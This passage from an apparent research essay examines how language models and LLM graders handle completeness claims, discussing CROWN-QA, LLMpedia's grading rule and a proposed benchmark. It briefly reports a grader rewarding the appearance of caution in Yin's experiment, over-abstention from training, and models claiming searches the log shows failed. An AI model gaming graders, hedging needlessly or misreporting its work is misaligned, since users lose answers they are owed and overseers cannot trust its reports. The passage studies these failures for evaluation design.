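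None of these training studies tested completeness claims, which require a different skill. In the sets by Sato and colleagues, the evidence becomes sufficient when the missing fact appears, whereas in CROWN-QA the fact never appears in the record, and "no" becomes correct only because the record is complete. A model could do well in training by learning to abstain unless it finds the answer in the text, but it would then answer "unknown" to every question where "no" is justified. Abstention training might therefore increase under-closure, which researchers could check by running CROWN-QA before and after the training.

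CROWN-QA's pairs would make better training material, with the model rewarded only when it gets both halves of a pair right. Min and colleagues tested prompts but not training. A model trained on such pairs might just memorize that a "master index" is complete and a "highlights digest" isn't, so the test should use types of source not seen in training.

### Graders make the same mistake

A grader has to decide what missing evidence means, and it can over-close or under-close just as the model can. For *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from their parameters. A second model checked claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia or other selected websites and labeled each one "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Its instructions require the verdict "insufficient", "NEVER 'refuted'", when the evidence doesn't mention something.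 For example, an article that gives a school's founding year as 1850 refutes the claim that it was founded in 1920, but an article that mentions only the school's location doesn't.

For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. A grader without the rule would have treated insufficient evidence as refutation and called nearly a third of the claims false. If developers used those verdicts as rewards, they would train the model to avoid true but obscure facts, which would make its lists shorter.

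The grader still broke the rule occasionally. A program changed 2.3% of "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because their explanations used phrases such as "does not mention". When a human expert reviewed a sample, agreement was lowest on "refuted", at 82% for Wikipedia evidence and 70% for the other websites. These rates are uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. At 82%, the expert would have accepted 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia, but by the paper's totals, the expert gave only 24 such verdicts.

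LLMpedia uses an open-world rule, under which a claim is not refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. This suits Wikipedia articles, which leave out most of what is true about their subjects, but it is wrong for complete lists. If a model claims that Einstein won two Nobel Prizes and the evidence is a complete list of the people who did, his absence refutes the claim, but a grader that follows the rule literally has to answer "insufficient". The 1.2% is therefore best read as a minimum. A better rule would treat a claim as refuted when it is missing from a source that is complete for the claim's scope, and the grader would need to be told which sources are complete.

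Automatic fact-checkers are especially bad at recognizing insufficient evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in a recent competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence. It also cites Joren and colleagues, who found that small models often abstain or make mistakes when the evidence is sufficient, while large models tend to answer even when it isn't. A large model used as a grader may therefore lean towards over-closure.

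Graders can also reward the appearance of caution. In Yin's experiment, the automatic judge that supplied the training rewards marked 56.2% of the shuffled model's answers as correct. Other models, which rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them, marked 5% as correct. A grader of scoped statements could fail in the same way if it gave credit for "in the sources I checked" without looking at which sources the model had checked.

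### A test for recall, records and search

No test described so far follows the same completeness claim through recall, a supplied record and a search. Such a test could use questions whose answers someone has published as a complete, dated list, such as the winners of a prize. It should include famous and obscure subjects, short and long lists, and some lists that changed after the model's training cutoff. The model would answer each question in all three settings:

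| Where the answer comes from | What the researchers vary | When "that is all" is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fame, date and length of the list | The model's lists of this kind are complete often enough to pass the threshold |
| A record in the prompt | Whether the record is complete, partial, or complete for a narrower scope | The record is complete for the question's scope |
| A search | Whether the archive is complete, partial, out of date or not responding | The agent searched all of a complete, current archive and judged the documents reliably |

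Half the prompts shouldn't mention completeness, because users rarely ask a chatbot how complete its answer is. The other half should state the penalty for a false claim. The model should answer in its own words, because fixed labels such as "certified negative" may have confused the models in CROWN-QA and can't show which scope a model would state unprompted.

Each answer would get three scores. The first would measure the precision and recall of the items listed. The second would grade the claim to completeness, giving 1 if it is true, −k if it is false and 0 if the answer makes no such claim. A bare list would count as a claim to completeness if ordinary readers would take it as one. The third would check the stated scope against the record or the search log. A correct scope should get a small reward, say 0.2 points, because otherwise "there may be others" would score as well as "I searched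 the archive up to June". With k = 3, that reward would raise the confidence a model needs before saying "that is all" from 0.75 to 0.80.

For records and searches, the grader can see whether the evidence supported a claim, so an "only" that is true but unsupported should count as an error. For recall from parameters, the grader can't see this in a single answer and has to measure frequencies across many. Among the lists a model calls complete, the share that really are complete should be above the threshold for each kind of question. Distinguishing a share of 75% from one of 66% takes roughly a hundred lists of each kind. To catch under-closure, researchers would find the kinds of questions on which the model's lists are nearly always complete and count how often it hedges anyway.

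Developers should test the grader before relying on its scores. The test should include pairs of answers that are identical except that one contains the word "only", pairs of sources that differ only in coverage, and a few answers that claim to have searched an archive when the log records a failed search. People should also review a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including those that found nothing wrong.
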